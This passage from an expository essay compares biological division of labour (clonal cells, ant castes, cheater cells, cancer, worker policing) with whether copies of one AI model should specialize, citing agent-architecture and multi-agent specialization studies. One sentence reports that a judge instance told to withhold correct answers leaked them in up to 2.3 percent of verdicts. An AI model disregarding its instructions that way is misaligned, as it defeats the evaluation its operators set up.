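A clonal raider ant that is nursing or foraging can still lay eggs later, but a body cell in *Volvox* or a sterile flatworm soldier normally never reproduces.

### What a sterile unit gives up

Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, writes Hamilton's rule for a helper that raises its mother's young:

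*b* × *r*(siblings) > *c* × *r*(own offspring),

where *b* is the number of extra siblings and *c* the number of offspring the helper loses. The shorter form, *r* × *b* > *c*, fits a cell, because its offspring are copies of itself and its relatedness to them is 1. A sexual animal passes only half its genes to each of its young, so it loses less by giving one up. The table shows how much help must add when a helper gives up 10 offspring.

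| Helper | *r* to the offspring it helps | *r* to its own offspring | Extra offspring needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell in a clone | 1 | 1 | More than 10 |
| Cell in a slightly mixed group | 3/4 | 1 | More than 13.3 |
| Cell in a more mixed group | 1/2 | 1 | More than 20 |
| Animal raising full siblings | 1/2 | 1/2 | More than 10 |
| Ant worker raising full sisters only | 3/4 | 1/2 | More than 6.7 |
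| Animal raising half-siblings | 1/4 | 1/2 | More than 20 |

The ant worker seems to need the least, but her colony also raises brothers, to whom she is related by only 1/4. If the colony raises equal numbers of sisters and brothers, her average relatedness to them is 1/2, and she again needs more than 10.

If the cell in the clone adds only 8 offspring, selection removes its sterility, even though every cell shares the gene. Clonality therefore permits extreme specialization, but the gain has to come from something else, such as separating tasks that interfere with each other.

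Bourke defines conflict as a situation in which members of a group would pass on the most genes under different outcomes. By this definition, a body's need to balance growth against reproduction is a trade-off but not a conflict, because the same balance is best for its germ cells and its body cells.

### Staying together or coming together

Cells can form a group by staying attached after they divide, which makes the group a clone, or by gathering from separate places, which may mix lineages. Fisher, Cornwallis and West (2013), in *Group Formation, Relatedness, and the Evolution of Multicellularity*, compared 149 species whose cells stay attached with 19 whose cells gather. These 168 species represent 17 of about 25 separate origins of multicellular life. The statistics allowed for shared ancestry, since closely related species are not independent tests.

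In 9 of the 12 lineages that form clonal groups, some species can complete their life cycle only as a multicellular body, as mammals do. Cells in all five lineages that form groups by gathering can still live and reproduce alone, as slime mold amoebae do when food is plentiful.

| Trait | Clonal groups compared with gathered groups | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cell types | About 6 times as many | 0.0008 |
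| Chance of having sterile cells | About twice as high | 0.02 |
| Share of sterile cells, in species that have them | About 3 times as high | 0.41 |
| Number of cells | About 100 times as many | 0.27 |

The first two differences are statistically significant by the usual standard, but the last two could be due to chance. Clonal species are thus more likely to have sterile cells, but the study doesn't show that a larger share of their cells is sterile. That comparison was mostly between volvocine algae and cyanobacteria on one side and slime molds on the other. Fisher and colleagues also inferred relatedness from how groups form instead of measuring it. Some groups that form when separate cells gather are nearly clonal, so this method would tend to hide an effect of relatedness, not create one.

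A bigger worry is that clonal groups may also share a habitat, since they mostly originated in water. *The evolution of multicellular complexity* (Fisher, Shik and Boomsma, 2020) reused the data for 139 species and 14 origins of multicellular life. All eight lineages that originated in water form clonal groups, compared with two of the six that originated on land. One proposed reason is that currents carry loose cells apart, so cells in water must stay attached to remain a group. Six of the eight water lineages became permanently multicellular, compared with only one of the six land lineages.

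Habitat and clonality are therefore hard to separate in so small a sample. Fungi, the only land lineage that became permanently multicellular, form clonal groups, which favors relatedness as the explanation. But plasmodial slime molds also form clonal groups on land and never became permanently multicellular, and plants have about ten times as many cell types as fungi although both are clonal. According to the 2020 paper, clonality is necessary but not sufficient.

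### Starting again from one cell

Copying errors produce mutant cells, so a body that begins as a clone does not stay genetically uniform. Some mutants may be cheaters, which benefit from the work of other cells while doing less themselves. Most animals and plants pass through a single-cell stage, such as a fertilized egg, which limits how far cheaters can spread.

Suppose that a cooperating cell leaves 1 + 2*p* offspring, where *p* is the proportion of cooperators in its group, and that a cheater in the same group leaves 1.5 times as many. In a group that is half cheaters, each cooperator leaves 2 offspring and each cheater leaves 3. If new groups always have the same mixture as one another, cheaters take over. If each new group grows from one cell, a cheater's descendants live only with other cheaters and leave 1.5 offspring each, while cooperators live only with cooperators and leave 3.

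Starting each group from a single cell restores genetic identity within the group and leaves the genetic differences between groups, where selection can act on them. A bud of thousands of cells can instead carry both cheaters and cooperators into the next generation.

Selection among groups also requires that groups resemble their offspring. *Spontaneous Emergence of Multicellular Heritability* reports that newly formed clonal groups already resemble their offspring substantially, and that a group's trait is nearly always more heritable than the cell trait underlying it.

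In 2002, Lewis Wolpert and Eörs Szathmáry proposed another benefit of shared genes. Cells build a body by exchanging signals, and they may not do this reliably if their genes differ. Jahan, Scott and colleagues examined this idea in *Testing the coordination hypothesis* (2024), using the slime mold *Dictyostelium discoideum*, whose gathered amoebae crawl as a slug before they build their stalk. They mixed ten clones with descendants that had divided more than 200 times without forming a slug. These lines had acquired new mutations but had had no opportunity to evolve ways of exploiting one another.

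The mixtures moved toward light about as well as expected and produced more spores than expected. The only sign of poor coordination was that fewer cells both migrated and became spores. This weakly supports the hypothesis, though a few hundred divisions may be too few for serious incompatibilities to build up.

Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin (2024), in *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity*, extended the 2013 data set and found that permanently multicellular species with a single-cell stage in every generation had no more cells or cell types than those that can also reproduce by budding or breaking apart. An occasional single-cell stage may be enough to keep cheaters rare. Some bodies also go through an equivalent stage as they grow, since a plant's branch grows from one or a few stem cells.

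### Mutations and cancer

Relatedness across the whole genome can be nearly 1 while relatedness at one gene is 0. Only one cell and its descendants carry a new mutation, so if it makes them multiply faster than other cells, selection among cells favors it even though this harms the body, which is how cancers arise.

Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022), in *Multicellularity in animals*, argue that cancers differ from other cheaters because a tumor normally dies with its host. Its cells' adaptations are lost, and the next tumor starts without them. The body's defenses, such as genes that suppress tumors, pass through the germ line and can improve over many generations. Consistent with this argument, a few cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and clams that spread from one animal to another show adaptations for avoiding the new host's defenses.

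Mutations in the germ line can pass to the next generation. In men, some mutations make sperm-producing stem cells divide more, so more of the sperm carry these mutations as the man ages. The same mutations cause developmental disorders in children who inherit them. Every cell of an affected child carries the mutation, so selection between individuals can act on it.

Many animals reduce this risk by setting their germ cells aside early. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* does so after four cell divisions, and from then on a mutation elsewhere in the body cannot reach the eggs or sperm. Earlier separation means fewer divisions in which a cheater can arise and still leave descendants.

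### Mixed groups and fused bodies

Natural fruiting bodies of the slime mold *D. discoideum* are nearly clonal. In 2011, Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues kept the species at low relatedness in the laboratory, so cells of different lineages mixed. Cheaters, which contributed less to the stalk, became more common, and the lines lost the ability to cooperate in building fruiting bodies. Selection between groups normally keeps such mutants rare.

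A body that grew from one cell can become genetically mixed if it fuses with another. Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016), in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, compared lines of the fungus *Neurospora crassa* that could fuse with other individuals with lines that could not. Cooperation stayed high in the lines that could not fuse but fell in every line that could, where the average spore yield dropped threefold. Mutants caused the decline by investing less in the body and doing better than normal fungus when the two fused. Because the lines differed in their ability to fuse, this is more direct evidence for the effect of relatedness than any comparison between species.

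The known example among animals is *Botryllus*, a colonial sea squirt. When two colonies fuse, some strains stop contributing to the body and survive only as stem cells in the shared blood and as eggs and sperm, while the other strain's body supports them. Species whose members can fuse usually have recognition genes that restrict fusion to close relatives.

### Workers that lay eggs

In ants, bees and wasps, an unfertilized egg develops into a male, so a worker that has never mated can still have sons. The relevant relatedness is the chance that a gene copy in the worker is also in the male. It is 1/2 for her own sons and 1/4 for the queen's sons, who are her brothers. For other workers' sons, it averages

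1/8 + 1/(4*n*),

where *n* is the number of males that fathered the workers in equal shares. That is 3/8 with one father, 1/4 with two and 0.15 with ten.

When the workers in a hive have ten different fathers, as in honeybees, a worker passes on the most genes by laying her own eggs, but she passes on more by rearing the queen's sons than by rearing other workers' sons. Selection can therefore favor both laying eggs and removing those that other workers lay, as Francis Ratnieks argued in 1988. Howe and colleagues note in their 2022 review that honeybee workers do remove such eggs quickly, a behavior biologists call worker policing.

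When a queen mates with only one male, her workers are more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's, so relatedness gives them no reason to police each other's egg-laying. Policing could still be worthwhile if laying eggs takes workers away from useful jobs.

Clonal ants make it possible to tell apart the two reasons for policing, because every egg in the colony carries the same genes whichever ant lays it. In 2003, Annett Hartmann and colleagues found that workers of the clonal ant *Platythyrea punctata* attack nestmates that begin to lay when the colony already has enough egg-layers. In 2013, Serafino Teseo and colleagues reported that clonal raider ants attack, and often kill, nestmates whose ovaries are active while the rest of the colony is caring for brood. Since differences in relatedness cannot explain policing in these species, it presumably benefits the colony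 by keeping its work and reproductive cycle on schedule. An attack by one ant on another is therefore not proof of a genetic conflict.

Honeybee workers are mostly sterile, which is puzzling because their average relatedness is far below 1/2. According to the 2022 review, colonies with permanently sterile workers evolved only where a queen mated with one male for life, which made workers as closely related to their siblings as to any offspring of their own. Queens began to take more mates later, when workers could no longer leave to found their own colonies.

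### Whether clonality and a gain in output are enough

Biologists disagree about what a group needs, besides shared genes, to evolve a complete division between germ and soma. According to Gavrilets, one side holds that the gain from specializing is enough when the cells are genetically identical. The other side holds that groups also need controls on cheating, such as early separation of the germ line, control by the mother or mutual policing.

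His simulations support the first position, and in them some colonies evolved complete germ and soma within a million generations. A mutation could turn a cell into a cheater by raising its fertility and lowering its contribution to the colony's survival. The colonies had no policing and no special protection for the germ line. Cheaters gained within their own colony, but surviving colonies broke up into single cells that each founded a new one, so a cheater's descendants lived in colonies that survived poorly. Frequent mutation produced more cheaters, but it still helped specialization evolve by supplying the necessary changes.

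The model shows that a group can do without the extra controls, but it includes a single-cell stage in every generation, which is itself a strong control on cheating. Its colonies were also small, mostly 16 to 64 cells. A colony takes 63 divisions to reach 64 cells, so if one division in a million produced a cheater, about one such colony in 16,000 would contain a new cheater. A body of ten trillion cells would produce about ten million of them.

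In a recent exchange with Bourke, Jacobus Boomsma argues that conflict played almost no part when multicellular bodies and insect colonies first evolved. Bourke agrees about bodies, because the first ones were clones of so few cells that mutations were negligible. In his view, controls on conflict became important only as bodies grew. He disagrees about insects, because a family is not a clone even when its members are as closely related to their siblings as to their own offspring.

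His main example is the replacement of the founding queen. In an ordinary family where both sexes have two sets of chromosomes, a daughter who takes over from her mother has young related to her by 1/2. Her sisters, who had been raising siblings related to them by 1/2, now raise nieces and nephews related to them by 1/4. In a clone, all these figures would be 1, so it would make no difference who reproduced. Taborsky and colleagues likewise conclude that roles typically arise at first without enforcement by group members, and that dominance and coercion matter more at later stages of social evolution.

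Comparisons among living species don't settle whether controls on cheating cells made complex bodies possible. Howe and colleagues found in 2024 that species that set their germ cells aside early had more cell types for their size (*p* = 0.012), as one would expect if suppressing cheaters allowed more specialization. But the link disappeared when they left out animals. The only other group in the data with an early germ line is among the volvocine algae, where evolving one did not bring a comparable increase in complexity. Early separation might also help for a reason unrelated to cheating, because cells that no longer need to be able to form eggs or sperm may be freer to specialize.

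Sponges, the freshwater polyp *Hydra* and many flatworms don't separate germ cells from body cells early in development. Some laboratory strains of the flatworm *Schmidtea mediterranea* have reproduced only by splitting for decades, apparently without ill effects. These animals are strong evidence that specialized bodies don't require complete germ-line separation. The evidence that cheating is harmless in these animals is weaker, because biologists have little data on which mutant cell lineages arise and whether they spread.

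## Group size, flexibility and the costs of specializing

Even a clone with no internal conflict can be too small for specialists. If a job takes up 1 percent of a group's working time, a full-time specialist in a group of ten would be busy for only a tenth of the day. A group of 100 has just enough of this work for one specialist. As a group grows, more of its jobs provide enough work for a full-time specialist, so it can have more kinds of specialist.

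Larger groups also need proportionally fewer spare specialists. Demand varies, so a group with just enough specialists for an average day will often have too few. The table shows how many specialists a group needs to meet demand on at least 95 percent of days if the job still makes up 1 percent of the work, requests arrive at random (a Poisson distribution), and each request occupies one specialist for a day.

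| Group size | Specialists for an average day | Specialists for 95 percent of days | Average share of them idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 67 percent |
| 1,000 | 10 | 15 | 34 percent |
| 10,000 | 100 | 117 | 15 percent |

The idle specialists still have to eat. They make up 2 percent of the smallest group and less than 0.2 percent of the largest.

### Cell types and body size

Bell and Mooers (1997), in *Size and complexity among multicellular organisms*, estimated the number of specialized cell types in a wide range of organisms. Larger organisms had more cell types, and the pattern did not depend on shared ancestry. Other factors also matter, since animals have more cell types than plants of the same size, and brown algae have fewer than either.

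The number of cell types rises more slowly with body size than the number of species does with the size of an ecological community. Bell and Mooers attribute this to the small value of a single specialized cell in a large body, where all the cells share its product. Each cell gets a hundredth of that product in a body of 100 cells, but only a millionth in a body of a million. A large body therefore has room for a new cell type but needs many cells of that type before it gains much. This weakens the argument from spare capacity, at least for products that the whole body uses up.

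The pattern may not hold at every scale. *Organismal size, metabolism and the evolution of complexity in metazoans* notes that body size and the number of cell types are correlated across the major animal groups but not among close relatives. It considers whether the energy needed to support extra cell types and the limits a lineage inherits could explain this. Fisher and colleagues could not fit one power law to their data on cell numbers and cell types, so they fitted separate ones for small and large organisms. None of these comparisons establishes whether larger bodies led to more cell types or more cell types made larger bodies possible.

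### Worker castes and colony size

Ants are better for testing the direction of causation, because castes evolved many times within one family. *Larger colony sizes favoured the evolution of more worker castes in ants* (Bell-Roberts, Turner and colleagues, 2024) covers 794 species. Colonies ranged from 7 workers to more than 14 million, with a median of 300. About three-quarters of the species had a single worker caste, and the rest had two to four. Multiple castes had evolved at least 27 times.

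Across the 436 species with data on both traits, larger colonies had more castes. The regression coefficient was 0.17 (95 percent interval 0.11 to 0.24), which means about 19 percent more castes for each tenfold increase in colony size.

The researchers then tested the direction of cause in three ways:

- They compared four causal models, using the 94 species with complete data. The best-supported model had a weight of 0.67 out of 1, and in it only colony size directly affected whether a species had several castes.
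- They estimated how often lineages had switched between small and large colonies and between one caste and several. Multiple castes evolved only in lineages with more than 300 workers.
- They reconstructed ancestral colonies. The ancestors of species that evolved several castes had an estimated 1,025 workers, compared with 282 for the ancestors of species that kept one. Both estimates are very uncertain, with the first ranging from 137 to 9,065.

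The three methods agree, but they are not independent because they use overlapping data and the same family trees. Among 60 ant species with a single worker caste, the best-supported model also gave the opposite result, with variation in worker size leading to larger colonies. Bees and wasps don't fit the pattern well either. Wasps such as hornets and yellowjackets have no physical worker castes, and among bees only some stingless species have two. Having wings may limit differences in workers' body size, or a strong sting may make soldiers unnecessary, but there are too few independent cases to test these ideas.

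Species whose queens mate with more males also had more castes, although their workers are less closely related. Bell-Roberts and colleagues found that colony size probably explains this, since large colonies tend to have both. They excluded species that produce queens or workers without mating, so their result applies to families, not clones.

Turner, Bell-Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Larger colony sizes favour greater division of labour between queens and workers*, extended the work to reproduction. Workers are completely sterile in 42 percent of the 546 species they classified. Larger colonies favored bigger size differences between queens and workers, and the loss of workers' ability to mate. One analysis of 44 species found effects in both directions, with the loss of reproductive ability also favoring larger colonies. Complete sterility on its own showed no link to colony size.

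One proposed reason is that a worker in a large colony has little chance of replacing a dead queen, so she gives up little by losing the ability to do so. In a clonal colony, it would not matter which worker took over, but the colony would still need at least one that could.

According to Taborsky and colleagues, division of labor may be irreversible, because members who depend on one another's work find it increasingly hard to go back. But Turner and colleagues estimate that ants have gained complete worker sterility about 17 times and lost it about 20 times, though these figures depend on an uncertain reconstruction of the ancestors. Some termites, aphids and thrips have also lost their soldiers. These reversals suggest that specialists sometimes stop providing enough benefit to justify the resources they use.

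### When a specialist dies

Rueffler and colleagues found that selection for robustness, the ability to keep working after damage, counteracts specialization. Generalists have an advantage when losing the specialized parts means a complete loss of function, according to the University of Vienna's summary of their model, *The Evolution of Division of Labour* (2012).

The earlier example of two cells that help and reproduce illustrates this. If one member of a specialized pair dies, the other scores zero, because a lone helper has no offspring and a lone reproducer does not survive. A lone generalist that keeps its own help still scores half of what the pair did. The table's scores apply when a cell dies too late for the other to change its role.

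| Returns to helping, and who gets the help | Specialized pair | Generalist pair | Lone generalist | Generalists win if the chance of losing a cell exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating (α = 2), shared equally | 0.5 | 0.296 | 0.148 | 58 percent |
| Linear (α = 1), shared equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Linear (α = 1), all to the partner | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 67 percent |
| Diminishing (α = 1/2), all to the partner | 1 | 0.770 | 0.385 | 37 percent |

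The smaller the gain from specializing, the smaller the risk needed to cancel it. A lone cell does best with the same effort that suits a generalist pair, so every step toward specialization lowers what a surviving cell can do alone. In Rueffler and colleagues' method, this loss makes the curvatures *C* and *D* more negative.

Larger groups are less vulnerable to the loss of a specialist. If ten helper cells support ten reproducers and one cell dies, the group can keep nine-tenths of its output as long as the survivors redistribute the help. Twenty generalists would keep nineteen-twentieths, but that small advantage would not outweigh a substantial gain from specializing. A group of any size remains vulnerable if it depends on a single member, such as an ant queen.

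### When demand changes

Specialists in fixed proportions also waste capacity when the mix of work changes. Suppose a group of 100 has 50 specialists in each of two jobs, and each specialist completes one task a day. A group of 100 generalists works more slowly and completes 80 tasks a day in any mix. If there are 50 tasks of each kind, the specialists finish all 100. If there are 80 of one and 20 of the other, they finish 50 and 20 while 30 of them have nothing to do, so the generalists finish ten more tasks. The two groups tie when the split is 70 to 30.

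Simulations published by Ito and Higginson in 2025 support this reasoning. According to Taborsky and colleagues, specialization in these simulations can emerge in unchanging environments when members have little conflict of interest with the group. The simulations also suggest that selection favors some redundancy in the workforce, which might explain why social insect colonies contain so many idle workers.

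Even in a steady environment, a single death or a run of births can change how many workers a small group has for each job, and members then have to switch jobs more often. Chance therefore puts specialists at a disadvantage in small groups, much as a changing environment does.

### Roles that change with age or need

In many groups, members specialize for only part of their lives. Termites that live inside the wood they eat typically move through all the colony's tasks as they age, ending with reproduction, either at home or in a new colony. At any given time, the colony has members at each stage. Termites that leave the nest for food develop along separate paths, and some never reproduce. Age-based roles keep the supply of recruits steady because younger members replace those that die, but the group can adjust to a sudden change in demand only if members can speed up, delay or reverse the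 sequence.

In honeybee colonies that researchers stocked only with young bees, some bees began to forage about two weeks early. Gene Robinson, Robert Page and colleagues reported in 1992 that when a colony had only foragers, some went back to nursing.

Differences in response thresholds give a colony another kind of flexibility. Herman and colleagues point out that if workers have different thresholds, a stronger stimulus brings in more of them, so the response is proportional to the need. If every worker had the same sharp threshold, either none or all of them would tend to respond. Workers with high thresholds act as a reserve that the colony can call up without a separate signal.

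Units can also be partial specialists whose abilities overlap. Biologists call parts degenerate when they can stand in for one another in some conditions but do different things in others. *Degeneracy* describes a model in which each agent can do a limited set of tasks, one at a time, and argues that such overlap can protect a system better than each part's direct substitutes alone would suggest.

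A group can cover the loss of a unit through a chain of substitutions, even when no spare can do that unit's task. Suppose four units do tasks A, B, C and D, and they can do A or B, B or C, C or D, and D or A, respectively. A spare can do A or B. If the unit doing D dies, the spare cannot replace it, but the unit doing C can move to D, the one doing B can move to C, and the spare can take over B. If each of the four could do only its own task, the spare could not help.

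### Removing one kind of worker

Edward O. Wilson tested this flexibility in the early 1980s by removing small workers from *Pheidole* ant colonies until they no longer outnumbered the big-headed majors, which normally do little of the daily work. Within about an hour, the majors took over many of the small workers' jobs, including brood care. In a leafcutter ant, he removed about 90 percent of the foragers in the size class that cuts most of the leaves. The harvest did not fall in the short term, because slightly larger and smaller ants already on the trail did the cutting.

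Idle workers can also replace lost active ones. Daniel Charbonneau, Takao Sasaki and Anna Dornhaus reported in 2017 that when they removed the most active fifth of the workers from rock ant colonies, previously inactive ants replaced them within about a week. When they removed the least active fifth, no other ants became inactive to replace them. This is good evidence that idle ants can serve as a reserve, but not that selection produced idleness for this purpose, since young or weak ants might be idle anyway.

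These experiments tracked who worked, and how much, over hours or weeks, so they don't show how much relying on substitute workers reduces the number of offspring over a season. None of them used clones. Replacement can work in only one direction. In *Philophthalmus* flatworms, breeders can fight, but soldiers show little sign of becoming breeders.

### Cells held in reserve

Bodies keep some cells unspecialized, which lets them replace specialists that have lost the ability to divide. These stem cells can divide to produce both more stem cells and cells that go on to specialize. Stem cells in the human gut renew most of its lining every few days, and others in the bone marrow supply new blood cells. Most stem cells are not generalists in the sense used so far, because they don't do the work of the cells they replace. They can only produce replacements, usually for a single tissue.

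Some flatworms have stem cells that can produce a much wider range of cell types. In 2011, Daniel Wagner, Irving Wang and Peter Reddien gave flatworms a dose of radiation that destroyed their dividing cells and would otherwise have killed them. They then transplanted a single stem cell into each worm. In some of the worms, the transplanted cell's descendants restored the ability to regenerate and gradually replaced the worm's tissues.

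A reserve uses food without doing the body's daily work, and a cell that keeps its ability to divide can also give rise to a cancer. Some tissues manage largely without a separate reserve. If a surgeon removes two-thirds of a rat's liver, the remainder grows to roughly the original mass within a week or two, mostly through the division of ordinary liver cells, which, unlike heterocysts, can still divide after specializing.

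### When identical units stay generalists

Identical units should stay generalists when none of the three routes to specialization that Cooper and colleagues describe is open to them. This happens when returns don't accelerate, no unit has a better position than another, and each unit either keeps most of the benefit of its own work or cannot tell which role its neighbors have taken. Even when a route is open, the gain from specializing has to exceed what the group loses when specialists die, sit idle or are present in the wrong proportions. That is hardest in small groups that often lose members and whose work keeps changing.

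Generalists also do well when switching tasks takes little time, as in the Avida experiments by Goldsby and colleagues. A unit loses nothing by alternating between tasks that don't interfere with each other.

Field adds that mismatched productivity between partners may have been an obstacle to specializing for the first social bees and wasps. Suppose one female could feed eight larvae if she only foraged, while her partner could lay only four eggs in the same time. Half the forager's capacity would go to waste. Two generalists could each balance their own laying and foraging. The mismatch matters less in larger groups, which can pair one forager with two egg-layers.

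Millipedes, which have many similar body segments, and small colonies of volvocine algae show that generalists can persist for a very long time.

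## Which biological reasons to specialize hold for copies of one AI model

Copies of one AI model are close to the conditions in which identical units should stay generalists, because they can change jobs almost at once. A language model stores what it has learned as weights, billions of numbers that stay fixed while it works. An instance is one running copy of the model, with its own input and working memory, which holds the text it has read and written so far. An operator can start a thousand instances from the same weights and move any of them to a new job with one message. By contrast, an ant may take days or weeks to switch from nursing to foraging, and a mature heterocyst never changes back. Reasons to specialize that depend on slow or irreversible change may therefore not hold for copies of an AI model.

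### How copies come to differ

*Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) describes an AI agent as a model plus what software adds to it: a role, goals, a way of planning, stored knowledge, and tools such as a search engine or a calculator. Two agents can run on the same weights and differ in all of these additions.

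Instructions are the quickest way to make copies of a model differ. In one example from Orogat and colleagues, an agent had to plan a trip within a budget, with a search tool for looking up prices. When the instruction described the tool as optional, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, never used it and produced no valid plan. When the instruction described the tool as the way to get prices, GPT-4o-mini used it and completed the plan. Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model from Anthropic, used the tool either way.

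A copy's tools determine what it can do, and its working memory adds to what it knows from its weights. A copy that has just read a contract can answer questions about it, while one that hasn't can only guess. These differences disappear when the operator clears the working memory and withdraws the tools. Further training changes the weights, so a copy trained on medical records stays different even when its working memory is empty. Such a copy resembles the mutant cells of a *Streptomyces* colony more than an ant that has become a forager, although developers can go back to the original weights if they kept them.

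### Jobs that don't mix

Oxygen from photosynthesis can ruin a cell's nitrogen-capturing enzyme. Doing two jobs harms a copy of an AI model less drastically, but its working memory mixes everything it has read, and leftover text can interfere with its work. Orogat and colleagues tested this indirectly by feeding long documents and conversations to agents running gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. An agent that only looked up relevant passages scored 30.4 out of 100 on questions that need an overview of a long text. Adding recent history to its working memory lowered the score to between 0.7 and 25.4, depending on the amount added. On factual questions the same addition usually helped, raising the score from 33.2 to as much as 44.9. The researchers ran each setting once and never varied the number of jobs an agent had, so this is weak evidence that one job interferes with another.

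The case for specializing is clearer when two jobs need different information. In *Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), teams of three agents worked on competition math problems while a separate instance, which could see the correct answer, judged their submissions and wrote a hint after each wrong one. An instance that has read the answer can no longer solve the problem independently, so solving and judging need separate instances. The judge had instructions not to reveal the answer, but in some settings up to 2.3 percent of its verdicts on wrong submissions contained it word for word.

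Incompatible tasks are therefore a good reason to divide work among copies. The copies need separate working memories, but they don't need to specialize permanently, because a fresh instance of the same weights can take either job later.

Many teams of AI agents also separate planning from doing, on the assumption that one copy does both badly. Orogat and colleagues compared direct answers with answers that followed a plan from a separate call to the same model. For the strongest models they tested (GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5), the plan raised accuracy by at most 0.2 points on three sets of questions and lowered it by up to 3.8. Answering with a plan also took up to 15 times as long. The questions were short, and the study did not test longer work such as software engineering.

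### Start-up and switching costs

Start-up work for an algal cell is growth, while for a copy of a model it is mostly reading. Language models process text in tokens, pieces of about a word or less. Suppose two copies have ten tasks on each of two subjects. Each subject requires 40,000 tokens of background reading, and each task takes another 4,000. If both copies do five tasks on each subject, they process 240,000 tokens in total. If each sticks to one subject, they process 160,000. The generalists use 50 percent more, but with 100 tasks on each subject the difference falls to 9 percent. Operators can also store background that a model has already processed and load it into any copy, which shrinks the difference further. Avoiding repeated start-up work is therefore a weak reason for copies to specialize.

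Copies of an AI model usually gain little by specializing to avoid switching tasks. If a job takes ten minutes and a new instruction takes five seconds, a specialist that never switches saves less than 1 percent of its time. In the Avida experiments, specialists evolved when switching tasks carried a penalty, but copies avoid most of that penalty unless each new task requires a lot of new background. Copies also don't gain dexterity through repetition, as Adam Smith's workers did, because their weights stay the same, although they can keep notes.

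If a copy needs extra training to specialize, preparing it takes time and computing power before it does any useful work, and it cannot turn into a different specialist in five seconds. Such a copy is worth making only if the training improves its work enough and there is enough of that work to do.

Some work damages the cells that do it, which gives them a reason to protect a germ line. This reason hardly applies to copies of an AI model, because an instance's work doesn't change the weights and operators start new instances from the stored file, not from a working copy. A long job can fill an instance's working memory with errors, but an operator who discards that instance loses only its notes. The reason would apply to copies if developers trained the model further on text that its working copies had produced.

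### Position and group size

In a branching group, a cell's fixed position can start a division of labor. Copies of a model on a server have no fixed position, since any of them can take any request, but the background a copy has already read gives it something like a temporary one. If a subject requires 40,000 tokens of background and the next task adds 4,000, a copy that has read the background needs only the 4,000, while a fresh copy needs all 44,000, so it makes sense to send related tasks to the same copy for a while. Position is therefore a weak reason for these copies to specialize, and a stronger one for copies that control robots in different places or can exchange messages with only some of the others.

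A small group of cells or ants can't keep a full-time specialist busy, so group size can limit specialization. This limit doesn't apply to copies with the same weights, because an idle instance needs no computing time and an operator can start a specialist for one request and stop it afterward. Group size can matter for copies with extra training, because each differently trained copy needs hardware that holds its own weights, and that hardware may sit idle.

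Specializing has smaller drawbacks for copies of an AI model than for cells or insects, as well as smaller advantages. When a specialized instance fails, the operator can start another with the same instruction and any notes the failed one saved. When demand shifts, the operator can change the mix of roles within seconds. Roles might therefore be worthwhile even if the gain is small, provided that it outweighs the extra work of coordination.

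### When copies get in each other's way

Copies that do the same job at the same time may have to wait for each other. Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, used this to predict when equally capable agents should specialize. They started from Amdahl's law, a 1967 rule for how much faster a job runs on several processors. If a fraction *f* of the job can run in parallel, and that part runs *s* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

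*S* = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

If 80 percent of a job can run in parallel on four processors, the speedup *S* is 1/(0.2 + 0.2) = 2.5. Adding more processors can never raise *S* above 5, because the other 20 percent still takes the same amount of time.

Mieczkowski and colleagues divide a task into subtasks. The fraction *f*ᵢ is the share of the total time that subtask *i* takes, and *B*ᵢ is the number of agents that can do it at once. That number depends on the supply of workstations and on how crowded the route to them is. When an *N*th agent joins, subtask *i* speeds up by

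*s*ᵢ = min(*N*, *B*ᵢ) / min(*N* − 1, *B*ᵢ),

and the whole task speeds up by

*S* = 1 / Σ(*f*ᵢ/*s*ᵢ).

For two agents, *s*ᵢ is 2 if both can do the subtask at once and 1 if they can't. *S* is the task's parallelizability. When *S* is close to 2, two generalists can each do the whole task and finish almost twice as much as one would. When *S* is close to 1, a second generalist adds almost nothing, and the pair should do better by splitting the subtasks.

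Suppose two agents make onion soup. Carrying an onion to the pot takes 4 steps, cooking takes 10, bringing a bowl takes 3 and serving takes 3. These are 0.2, 0.5, 0.15 and 0.15 of the 20 total steps.

| Kitchen | Subtasks that only one agent can do at a time | Calculation | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pots, open floor | None | 1 / (0.1 + 0.25 + 0.075 + 0.075) | 2.00 |
| One pot, open floor | Cooking | 1 / (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.075 + 0.075) | 1.33 |
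| One pot, narrow passage from the onions and bowls | Cooking, carrying onions, bringing bowls | 1 / (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.15 + 0.075) | 1.08 |

With two pots, each agent should make its own soup. With one pot and a narrow passage, the formula suggests that one agent should handle the ingredients while the other brings bowls and serves.

The formula treats each subtask as if it had to finish before the next began, but an agent can fetch the next onion while the soup cooks. Two flexible agents that each did whatever the kitchen needed next could overlap the work as well as two fixed specialists could. Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't cover generalists that switch roles in this way. It also leaves out switching costs and the effort of coordinating. A low *S* is therefore a reason for copies to do different things at a given moment, but not a reason for any copy to keep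 its role.

### Three experiments in a simulated kitchen

The researchers tested the prediction in Overcooked-AI, a simple computer game in which two agents deliver soups. The agents were small neural networks, not copies of a language model, and they learned the game from scratch by trial and error, sharing their rewards.

The researchers measured specialization by counting how often each agent took each of seven actions, such as picking up an onion or serving a soup, and comparing the two distributions using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The divergence is 0 if both agents have the same mix of actions and 1 if they share none. It rises slowly at first as the mixes become more different. If one agent divides its actions 75 to 25 between two kinds and the other divides them 25 to 75, the score is only 0.19.

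The first experiment covered 3,200 kitchens, with 14 floor plans, five recipes and varying numbers of workstations. About 75 percent of the pairs specialized, scoring at least 0.5. Pairs averaged 0.77 in kitchens with one pot and 0.57 in kitchens with two, while the number of bowls or serving stations made no significant difference. Specialization fell as predicted parallelizability rose, with an average correlation of −0.49. A classifier based on the prediction was right about 74 percent of the time, no better than guessing "specialist" for every kitchen.

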